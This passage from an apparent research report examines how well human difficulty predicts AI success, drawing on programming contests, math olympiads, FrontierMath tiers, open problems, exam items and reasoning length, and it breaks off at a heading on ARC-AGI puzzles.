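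OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said that it solved 11 of them on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 solved the 11 and an experimental model solved the last. Human teams solved at least ten of those 11, and the number of teams that solved each ranged from a handful to nearly all. For a system this strong, human difficulty could predict at most which one problem would take more than one submission.

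The two systems used different numbers of attempts. According to a comment on jonathanirvings's blog, Gemini made 17 submissions on the ten problems it solved. Gemini also had several agents propose, run and improve solutions before it submitted anything, so it tried more solutions than it submitted.

### Contests in 2026

In 2026, AI systems outperformed the best human contestants in other contests too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system beat every human entrant in a contest on AtCoder, another leading programming contest site.

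The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, took place in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600. The system had the same time limit, internet restrictions and submission limits as the contestants. A gold medal required 361.12 points. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score among nearly 400 human contestants, 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

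The gold-medal threshold had been 438.3 the year before, which suggests that the 2026 problems were harder for people. Nemotron's best score nevertheless rose from 502 to 535.4. Ginsburg built the 2026 system specifically for the contest, using lessons from the previous year's problems, so the higher score doesn't mean that the new problems were easier for AI. The total also doesn't show whether the system lost points on the problems people found hardest.

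In Ginsburg's tests on the 2025 problems, a system's place on the human scale depended greatly on how it was trained and used. A small Nemotron model scored 130 points at first and 291 after further training on contest problems. It scored 468 when it could also generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine the best. This last step changed only how the model was used, but it raised the score from well below the gold-medal threshold to above it.

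Contest ratings become less useful as AI systems surpass the best human contestants. Testers then need to compare the difficulty of problems that no contestant solves, and the rating formula can't do that.

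## Olympiad and research mathematics

In 2024 the best AI systems earned the equivalent of a silver medal in a mathematical olympiad for school pupils, and by late 2026 they were solving problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Human results are therefore no longer available for the hardest problems that AI systems can solve. Human solve rates indicate the difficulty of contest problems, but harder problems have only expert ratings, and difficulty estimates for open problems rest on little more than guesses and the problems' reputations.

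### Olympiad problems from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days, and judges mark each proof from 0 to 7. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, so problems 1 and 4 tend to be the easiest and 3 and 6 the hardest.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO and scored 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold of 29 listed on the IMO's *Results* page. The two problems they missed, 3 and 5, were the only ones in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. They solved problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants managed. Problem 5 was far easier for people, and about a third of contestants did well on it, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* by Epoch AI, a research group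 that tracks AI progress.

Pairing each problem the systems solved with each one they missed gives eight pairs. Contestants did better on the solved problem in five pairs, worse in two, and about equally well in the last, problems 2 and 5. Both pairs in which they did worse involve problem 6. The systems had much more time than the contestants, who get nine hours in all. Willison notes that the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. If problem 6 was among the slow ones, a strict time limit would have left it unsolved and removed both exceptions.

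At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems and missed problem 6, another combinatorics puzzle. Problem 6 also stumped 569 of 630 contestants, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Human difficulty therefore predicted the result perfectly, but so would any other measure that ranked problem 6 as the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while problem 6 was much harder than anything AI had solved.

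Publicly available models did worse, and less predictably. None of those tested at the time solved problem 1, which was among the easiest for contestants. Australia's six contestants, for example, scored 41 out of 42 points on it, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*.

The 2026 results allow a finer comparison because several weaker models attempted every problem. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding assistant company Cline, reports scores for eight models and the median score of all contestants. The table adds the results of 30 contestants from China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa, taken from the IMO and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). These teams are stronger than average.

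| Problem | Median, all contestants | Mean, 30 contestants | Full marks, 30 contestants | Mean, eight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6.9 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 13 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.4 | 26 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.4 | 17 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.9 | 10 | 3.4 |

The rank correlation between the contestants' mean scores and the AI models' mean scores is 0.89, or 0.88 using the 30 contestants' medians instead of their means. A random ordering of six problems would match this well only about one time in 60. The disagreements are also small. Problem 5 was easier than problem 4 for AI only because the weakest model scored 3 on problem 5 and 2 on problem 4.

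Averaging over eight models helps here, as it did with METR's tasks. GLM 5.2 followed the human order of difficulty exactly, with full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and no points on the rest. Kimi K3 departed from that order, getting full marks on problem 3 but only 4 points on problem 2, even though nearly twice as many of the 30 contestants had solved problem 2 as problem 3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42, so its results have no order of difficulty to predict.

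Cline used each model's best score from several attempts at each problem, and other AI models graded the attempts. Both choices probably raise scores, and taking the best score could hide some unreliable results on the easier problems.

### Subject and type of answer

All three problems that the leading systems missed in 2024 and 2025 were in combinatorics. In 2024 they missed only the two combinatorics problems, which would happen by chance one time in 15. A tester might conclude that predictions of AI success should be lowered for combinatorics.

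A correction for combinatorics would not have stayed accurate for long. In 2025 the gold-medal systems solved problem 1, which is also combinatorial and asks how to cover a triangle of points with lines. By 2026 the weak subject for many models was geometry. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* describes models' results on the United States olympiad from MathArena, which tests models on new contests before the solutions can enter their training data. Only GPT-5.4 got full marks on one geometry problem, because the other models used long coordinate calculations instead of a geometric argument. Yet DeepMind had solved the geometry problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaGeometry 2, a system built for that subject. Which subject is hard depends on how developers built and trained the system, so a correction estimated on one generation may be wrong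 for the next.

On the second day of the same contest, models averaged 93.5% on problem 4, 58.3% on problem 5 and 49.4% on problem 6. These scores match the usual olympiad ordering of problems from easiest to hardest, even though problem 5 was geometry and problem 6 was number theory.

A model's success in a contest can depend more on the kind of answer required than on the subject. *MathArena* (2025) covers over 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests. The best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the included competitions, but models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, where they had to write full proofs. A model can often reach the right number by spotting a pattern and guessing that it continues, but a proof has to show why it does. Rank on a numerical contest therefore predicts the ability to write proofs better for humans than for models.

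Six problems a year are too few to separate the effect of subject from that of general difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page has results for 1,734 items and 104 systems, enough to estimate how hard each problem is for AI and compare that with human results where contests publish them.

### Experts' ratings of contest problems

Ratings make it possible to compare problems from different contests. Epoch AI combined two scales into one. The first, from the training company Art of Problem Solving, grades whole classes of problems from 1 to 10. The second, the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, grades individual olympiad problems from 5 to 50 in steps of five. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) describes the middle of the scale as the lowest level at which team members from top countries might have trouble, so the scale is partly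 a judgment about contestants.

The table shows the best results on 2025 contests. The AIME is an American exam with 15 short-answer questions, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Rating | Problems | AI results |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1–13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | Easier olympiad problems | Public models solved each of five at least once |
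| 8 | Medium olympiad problems | Companies reported solutions to all four |
| 9 | Hardest olympiad problems | No solution to either of two |

The ratings put the broad difficulty levels in the right order, but near the limit of what models could do, the differences were small and partly reflected how consistently models solved problems within their ability. GPT-5 scored above 67% on both problems rated 6 and problems rated 7, and it solved every problem rated 6 at least once in four attempts.

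Because only two problems had a rating of 9, Epoch AI also gave Google's public version of Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO, problem 5 (rated 8) and problem 6 (rated 9). It failed both in all ten attempts. AlphaProof, a system of a different design, had solved problem 6 the year before, working in a formal language on a version that people had translated for it. Someone who tracked only language models would therefore have missed that an AI system had already solved a problem at a level that looked out of reach for language models.

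### FrontierMath's tiers

According to systems-analysis.ru, the original problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark range from advanced undergraduate and olympiad-style mathematics to current research, and most have a definite answer that a program can check. The mathematicians who wrote the problems rated how much background each one needs and estimated how many hours an expert would take to find the key idea and to work out the answer. Epoch AI groups the problems into four tiers, with research-level problems in Tier 4. The tiers are therefore based on difficulty ratings and time estimates, and no group of people took the whole test to produce solve rates.

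Models made progress on the lower tiers first. In mid-2025 the best score on Tier 4 was about 5%. Around that time, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems in Tiers 1–3 that models had solved in at least one run. A pool of models that excluded the two strongest had solved 46%, and Epoch AI put the limit for all models available at the time at 70%.

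A year later, scores were no longer lower on the harder tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the one remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

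The scores from 2025 and late 2026 are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of problems were faulty, so correcting them could raise a strong model's score by several points. That is small compared with the rise of more than 90 points, but it could still make comparisons between tiers less reliable, as faulty tasks probably did for the time bands of SWE-bench Verified.

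For early warning, the speed of AI progress is more troubling than the order in which tasks became solvable. Tier 4 was a sensible choice of "next" task in 2025, and AI systems did succeed on the lower tiers first, but Tier 4 scores rose from under 10% to 88% in only about half a year.

### Ratings of open problems

Nobody can measure a solve rate for a problem that no one has solved. In a separate collection of open problems, Epoch AI asked mathematicians to rate importance instead. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page defines four tiers:

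| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy with it as typical output |
| Major Advance | The typical person in a broad area such as number theory would take note |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

For each problem, contributors also estimated how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need to have a 50% chance of solving it. This is similar to a human completion time, except that it describes the best person available and nobody has solved the problems. In the first release, the estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Epoch AI warns in its *FrontierMath* announcement that the contributors themselves think these guesses are quite possibly "no better than noise".

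The first problem solved was in the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes it as a 2019 conjecture that the two mathematicians who posed it had tried several times to prove. At that point the collection had 15 problems, four of them in the lowest tier, according to the blog post *Moderately Interesting*. A problem chosen at random would have been in that tier 27% of the time, so this one success is weak evidence that the tiers predict AI success. In July, GPT-5.6 Pro did most of the work on a problem from the Solid Result tier. In August, a team of people working with AI solved a Major Advance problem by finding a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23.

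Those three solutions arrived in order of importance, which would happen by chance one time in six. The record is also shaky. Epoch AI later removed the first problem because it no longer seemed notable enough. It initially credited M23 to the human authors, one of whom said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September it added a label for joint solutions. It also removed a Breakthrough problem about knots because the checking program was unreliable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could verify, so an AI could not solve them however capable it was.

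Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of AI models on unsolved problems under fixed conditions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered both important and difficult from 652 posed by Paul Erdős that remained unsolved. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present the test as a systematic study, which announcements of single solutions cannot provide.

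With a larger budget and more attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved none of the other 63 in 172 attempts. As with GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks, most of the variation in success is between problems that a mathematician had put in the same class. Bloom's selection separates hard problems from neglected ones, but it didn't predict which of the hard ones would be solved first.

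Requiring proofs in Lean adds a second kind of difficulty, because a problem can remain unsolved on this test when Lean's library lacks a theorem that the proof needs. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a known theorem that was missing from the library.

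### Fame and years open

Fame and age do not seem to predict the order in which AI solves open problems. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Several far younger problems were still open at the end of November, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems. These were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem.

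Larger samples show the same pattern as the single cases, which could be flukes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them in their titles and abstracts.

| Rank by mentions | Problems | Solved since May 2026 | Solved per year, 1975–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 11–30 | 20 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 31–100 | 70 | 23 | 1.1% |
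| 101–300 | 200 | 63 | 1.3% |

AI solved about a third of the problems regardless of rank, except in the small top groups. Rank also barely predicted which problems people solved (last column), so this result doesn't count against human difficulty as a predictor. Famous problems are probably harder on average, but more people also work on them, and the two effects may roughly cancel. Mentions in the literature measure attention, so they are a poor substitute for a solve rate.

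The type of problem doesn't explain the order much better. Binder finds that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the previous decade. This is evidence against the view, suspected by some mathematicians, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

In one case, an easier problem clearly had to be solved no later than a harder one. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. On October 6, OpenAI published a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Any proof of the full hypothesis also proves this, so the weaker result meets the strict condition for an alarm set out in *Declare and Justify*. It came 45 days before the full proof, but few testers would have chosen it as an alarm. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026)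 quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined anyone proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The two proofs also came from different companies, so the 45 days do not measure how quickly one system improved.

### Which problems the companies tried

Any order taken from announcements depends on which problems companies tried and how much they spent. In October, OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to the model, including the weaker Riemann result. The success rate was 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, so the choice of problems can change the apparent success rate by a factor of several.

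The 372 included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model made progress on 18% of them and only 8% of the rest. This gap more likely reflects unequal effort than important problems being easier. Most results took about three hours of computing, but OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get the 7/8 result. Binder estimates that solving an open problem cost $110 on average for nine ordinary cases and $2.7 million, about 25,000 times as much, for the famous Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

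AI systems' failures on research problems are rarely made public. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Mathematicians' test of Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems is an exception. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight.

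Some problems stay open only because nobody has asked a capable model to solve them. One of OpenAI's ten results was a proof that non-sofic groups, a long-sought kind of algebraic structure, exist. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two already available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions when people asked.

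## Exam questions with measured human difficulty

Exam boards have far better data on human difficulty than olympiads do, because they try out questions on many test takers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students. Exam questions are short and unlike most dangerous tasks, but their difficulty for humans is measured with very little error, so they can be used to test how well human difficulty predicts AI success.

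### Estimating item difficulty

The share of people who answer a question correctly depends on who was asked, so a question given only to strong students looks easier than it is. Item response theory corrects for this by accounting for each person's ability. The usual procedure assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and finds the question difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. In the Rasch model, if everyone had the same ability, a question that 80% answered correctly would have a difficulty 1.4 units below that ability, and one that 20% answered correctly would have a difficulty 1.4 units above.

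Researchers estimate how difficult each question is for AI by treating each model as a test taker and fitting the same formula they use for human answers. They can't compare the human and AI difficulty values directly, because each set is relative to its own group of test takers, so they use a rank correlation to compare the order of the questions by difficulty.

The precision of a measured solve rate depends heavily on how many people attempt the question. If 70% of people can answer a question, the typical random error in its measured solve rate is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 people, 2.6 with 300 and 26 with three.

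Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, made one of the first comparisons of how difficult questions are for people and for AI. They used answers from 1,000 online workers, who judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether a phrase from a film review is positive. When they split the workers in half and estimated the difficulties separately, the two halves' rankings correlated at 0.992 for the first task and 0.987 for the second, so noise in the human data could explain almost none of the disagreement between people and AI.

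The AI difficulty estimates came from 1,000 small neural networks trained on different amounts of data, with some labels deliberately wrong, so that they ranged from poor to good. These estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.41 for sentence pairs and 0.33 for reviews. With a more complex type of network, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.39.

Laverghetta and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with 240 language models, some of them untrained. Each type of question had only 15 examples, so their lowest correlation, −0.28, is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.3. An extended version, *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2022), concluded that language models predict the human results consistently well for most types. However, the researchers had picked the seven types on which training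 improved the models most. The match would probably be worse on types that models can't learn, because their answers to those questions are close to guesses.

### Errors on easy questions

A correlation can be high even if a model sometimes fails at trivial questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which models make no mistakes. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule.

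Their human measure is closer to a difficulty rating than to an exam board's item difficulty. For addition they counted how often a digit is carried, and for anagrams they counted letters. They then converted these counts into the percentage of people that raters, mostly non-experts, would expect to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35 on this scale, and unscrambling "efe" scored 18.

Models made more errors as expected human difficulty rose, with high correlations in nearly every case. But almost no range of easy questions was free of errors. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

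Newer models also left fewer questions unanswered and gave more wrong answers instead. In a second experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. They rarely did so on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes first cleaning the question sets, so that models aren't blamed for faulty answer keys, and then finding the hardest set on which a model scores 100%. Its six mathematics sets range from single arithmetic operations to high-school problems.

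Later results suggest that failures on easy exam questions have become rare. Li and colleagues tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on four exams. Questions that most models got wrong made up between 0% and 1.3% of the third that people found easiest, depending on the exam. A single model may still have failed more of these easy questions, because the count leaves out those that only a few models got wrong.

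Outside exams, human difficulty does not always predict model difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in word puzzles with spelling restrictions, over 80% of people came up with "loll" and "illicit", while models missed each of these words 98% of the time.

### Medical, reading and mathematics tests

Li and colleagues studied 4,183 questions from four exams: the USMLE medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of reading in English, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. Human and AI difficulty correlated weakly, especially in medicine.

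| Exam | Rank correlation | Questions that at least 90% of models solved | Same, among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| The two reading tests | 0.31 and 0.30 | 36% and 46% | 22% and 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

Over 300 students answered each medical question, so noise in the human data can't explain the correlation of 0.13. The AI data are a more likely cause. For three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so the AI ranking of those questions depends only on whether zero, one or two models failed. Those failures may come from the weakest models or from occasional mistakes by good ones. The SAT results are limited because the test's publisher grades questions only as easy, medium or hard.

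### Correlations near a perfect score

The correlation between human difficulty and a model's success falls as the model approaches a perfect score, even if difficulty affects its chance of success as much as before. Suppose that chance follows the Rasch curve exactly and depends only on human difficulty, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Model's overall accuracy | Correlation between difficulty and success on single answers |
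|---|---|
| 50% | −0.41 |
| 93% | −0.24 |
| 99% | −0.10 |

In every row, making a question one unit harder multiplies the odds of an error by 2.7. The correlation shrinks only because so few errors remain. The multiplier is therefore a fairer test than the correlation of whether a strong model still struggles with the questions that people find hard.

Very weak models also have low correlations with human difficulty, because they fail or guess at nearly everything. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and models on sentences that are easy to misread, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Many people answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't state this. People answered 37% of such questions correctly, and the best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. In every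 model family, the larger models' order of question difficulty was closer to the human order. People saw the sentences one word at a time and couldn't reread them, whereas the models received the whole text, so the similarity isn't simply a result of identical conditions.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found the same effect of size across seven kinds of difficult sentence. The main disagreement was over misleading sentences like the one about the deer, which were harder for models than the other six kinds. The correlation between human and AI difficulty can therefore rise as weak models improve and fall again as they approach a perfect score, even if what makes a question hard doesn't change.

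### Where the remaining errors fall

The exam results allow a rough test of whether strong models still fail on the questions people find hard. If human difficulty made no difference, a third of the questions that more than a tenth of the models failed would come from the third that people found hardest. The actual share, calculated from the table of exam results, is about 40% in medicine, 40% and 46% on the reading tests, and 50% in mathematics. The failures therefore lean towards questions that are hard for people, but only slightly in medicine.

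*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides clearer evidence, because it reports results on Dutch word puzzles for both middling models and a very strong one. Each puzzle gives three clues that share one answer. For example, a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. All three succeeded on 57 puzzles, and none of them succeeded on 43.

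| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all puzzles | 39% | 59% | 89% |
| Accuracy on the 57 that all three people solved | 56% | 79% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 43 that nobody solved | 21% | 31% | 73% |
| Share of the model's errors that fall on those 43 | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| Correlation between people's success and the model's | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published success rates. For both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the odds of an error are about eight times as high on the puzzles nobody solved as on those everyone solved. The lower correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't necessarily mean that human difficulty has become less relevant. More than half of its errors fall on the 43 puzzles nobody solved, which make up 22% of the test.

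Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three quarters of the puzzles that all three people failed. Van Noord and Voors examined the ones it solved and found no single reason for its success. Part of the explanation may be that three people are too few to show that a puzzle is hard. If half of all Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, three chosen at random would still all fail it one time in eight.

Van Noord and Voors also looked for what makes a puzzle hard. Of the features they tested, how often the answer appears in Dutch newspapers correlated most strongly with accuracy, both for models (rank correlation 0.45) and for people (0.34). The length of the clues and the number of names in them made little difference. People and models may therefore agree on difficulty partly because both know common words better than rare ones. This agreement may not hold for subjects that are common in a model's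 training data but unfamiliar to most people.

Strong models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different companies scored close to the maximum and gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest questions. Many of their errors were on probability calculations or on topics where scientific knowledge is changing. On those topics, the official answer may be out of date. If several models share an error, testing more of them won't reveal whether the question is hard or faulty.

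### Models as substitutes for human test takers

Testing questions on hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers have asked whether models can estimate human difficulty instead. Li and colleagues gave each model the questions and correct answers and asked how hard students would find the questions. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the measured difficulties. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models generally underestimated the difficulty, and their ratings agreed more with one another than with the human results.

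Li and colleagues conclude that difficulty measured from models' answers matches human difficulty even less well than the models' difficulty ratings do. Their figures don't support this for models in general. Averaged over the four exams, the correlation with human difficulty is 0.28 for both the models' answers and their ratings. Only the models that are better at rating difficulty have ratings that correlate more strongly than this.

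The ratings were also poor at predicting a model's own mistakes. On average, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right 56% of the time. The figure for GPT-5 was 67%, and guessing would give 50%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models could identify the hardest tasks on a graduate economics exam, but their ratings of the other tasks were only weakly related to their success. Adding a misleading detail to a problem hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

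Another approach is to have models play students of different ability. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) created 168 simulated respondents by prompting each of 42 models four times, once with no role and once each as a weak, an average and a strong student. They tried to predict the Cambridge reading questions' discrimination, which is how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. Exam boards need to know this as well as difficulty, because a hard question may not show who is better at the subject.

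The simulated respondents' answers had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human difficulty values among questions at the same level of English. Asking the models to play students barely changed their results. They scored on average 0.56 percentage points higher as "strong students" than as "weak" ones, and the scores of only 8 of the 42 models put the three levels in the right order. Nearly all of the predictive value came from differences between models. One answer per question from each of the 42 models, without a role, gave a correlation of 0.21, while the four versions of a single model gave about zero.

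Models did somewhat better at predicting which wrong answers would be popular, with a correlation of 0.32, but they could hardly predict whether a wrong answer would attract mainly weak students (0.09). An exam board can therefore use a simulated class as a rough guide to which questions to review, but it still needs data from real students.

### Length of reasoning and human response time

Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning might indicate how long a person would need. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda and colleagues (2025), compared reasoning length with human response times on tasks such as arithmetic and logic. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between the two for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and reached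 0.97 between kinds.

The higher figure compares only seven averages, one for each kind of problem. A model could score well on it by writing more for logic puzzles than for sums, even if it wrote no more for hard sums than for easy ones. The correlation of 0.57 is more relevant to choosing between similar tasks, and it means the length of the reasoning accounts for about a third of the variation in response time.

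Question length could explain some of the match, since a long question takes people longer to read and may also prompt a model to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length correlated with human response time at 0.67. After the researchers controlled for length, the match was still clear for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. It was about as strong for all answers as for correct ones alone.

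Critics have argued that models produce long text by default, even for "2 + 2", and that the text may not reflect how they reach an answer. Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Within each of six kinds of problem, they measured the correlation between reasoning length and human response time. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the setting. But the setting also hardly changed the length of the reasoning, particularly in arithmetic, so this result doesn't show whether the correlations would hold if effort changed substantially.

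Their comparisons of easier and harder sums are better evidence against the habit explanation. In 47 of 48 comparisons, models wrote more when a sum had more numbers, more digits or a carried digit. The comparisons amount to far fewer than 48 independent tests, because the three effort settings gave nearly the same output. Carrying a digit clearly slowed people down when the sum was written in numerals but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's reasoning showed the same difference.

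How closely a model matches human response times depends on its training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on models trained to copy the reasoning of stronger models. The copying models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human response time was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied.

Reasoning length has one possible advantage over *BRIDGE* for early warning. It can be measured on tasks that every model fails, and *BRIDGE* can't estimate human time for those tasks. But the length may be of little use on tasks far beyond a model's ability. Van Noord and Voors found that when GPT-5.6 models ran out of tokens on the Dutch puzzles, the models had mostly been going over the same candidate answers again. In such cases, the tester's token limit determines the length of the reasoning, so the length doesn't indicate how long a person would need.

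## Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

Exam questions, olympiad problems and METR's software tasks are each one broad kind of task, and within each kind, AI systems usually do worse on the tasks that people find harder. The best-known claim to the contrary, now called Moravec's paradox, compares different kinds of task. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

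### Moravec's observation and the broader claim

The observation came from laboratory experience. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls that research groups in the early 1970s connected cameras and robot arms to computers that ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Later, two chess computers at Carnegie Mellon University played at the level of the world's top 100 players when someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

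Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the human brain do both very efficiently. People don't notice how hard these skills are because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, so a computer needs much less processing power to compete with them.

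Moravec roughly estimated that computers of the time were a million times more capable than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Moravec based the last estimate on the retina, calculating that a computer would need a billion calculations a second, the power of a leading supercomputer, to match its detection of edges and motion. These figures compare computing power, so they don't show how often a machine would succeed at any particular task.

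Results from software tasks, hacking contests and olympiads contradict a common short version of Moravec's paradox, which holds that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI, and the reverse. That version implies a negative correlation between human and AI difficulty. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticizes it in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026).

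Moravec's original observation is compatible with those results. Suppose three perception tasks are easier for people than three reasoning tasks, the reverse is true for an AI system, and the order of difficulty within each kind is the same for both. The rank correlation is −0.54 over all six tasks but 1 within each kind. Nine of the 15 pairs are inversions, and each pairs a perception task with a reasoning task. A tester could still rely on human difficulty if the alarm task and the dangerous task were of the same kind.

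### The ARC-AGI puzzles

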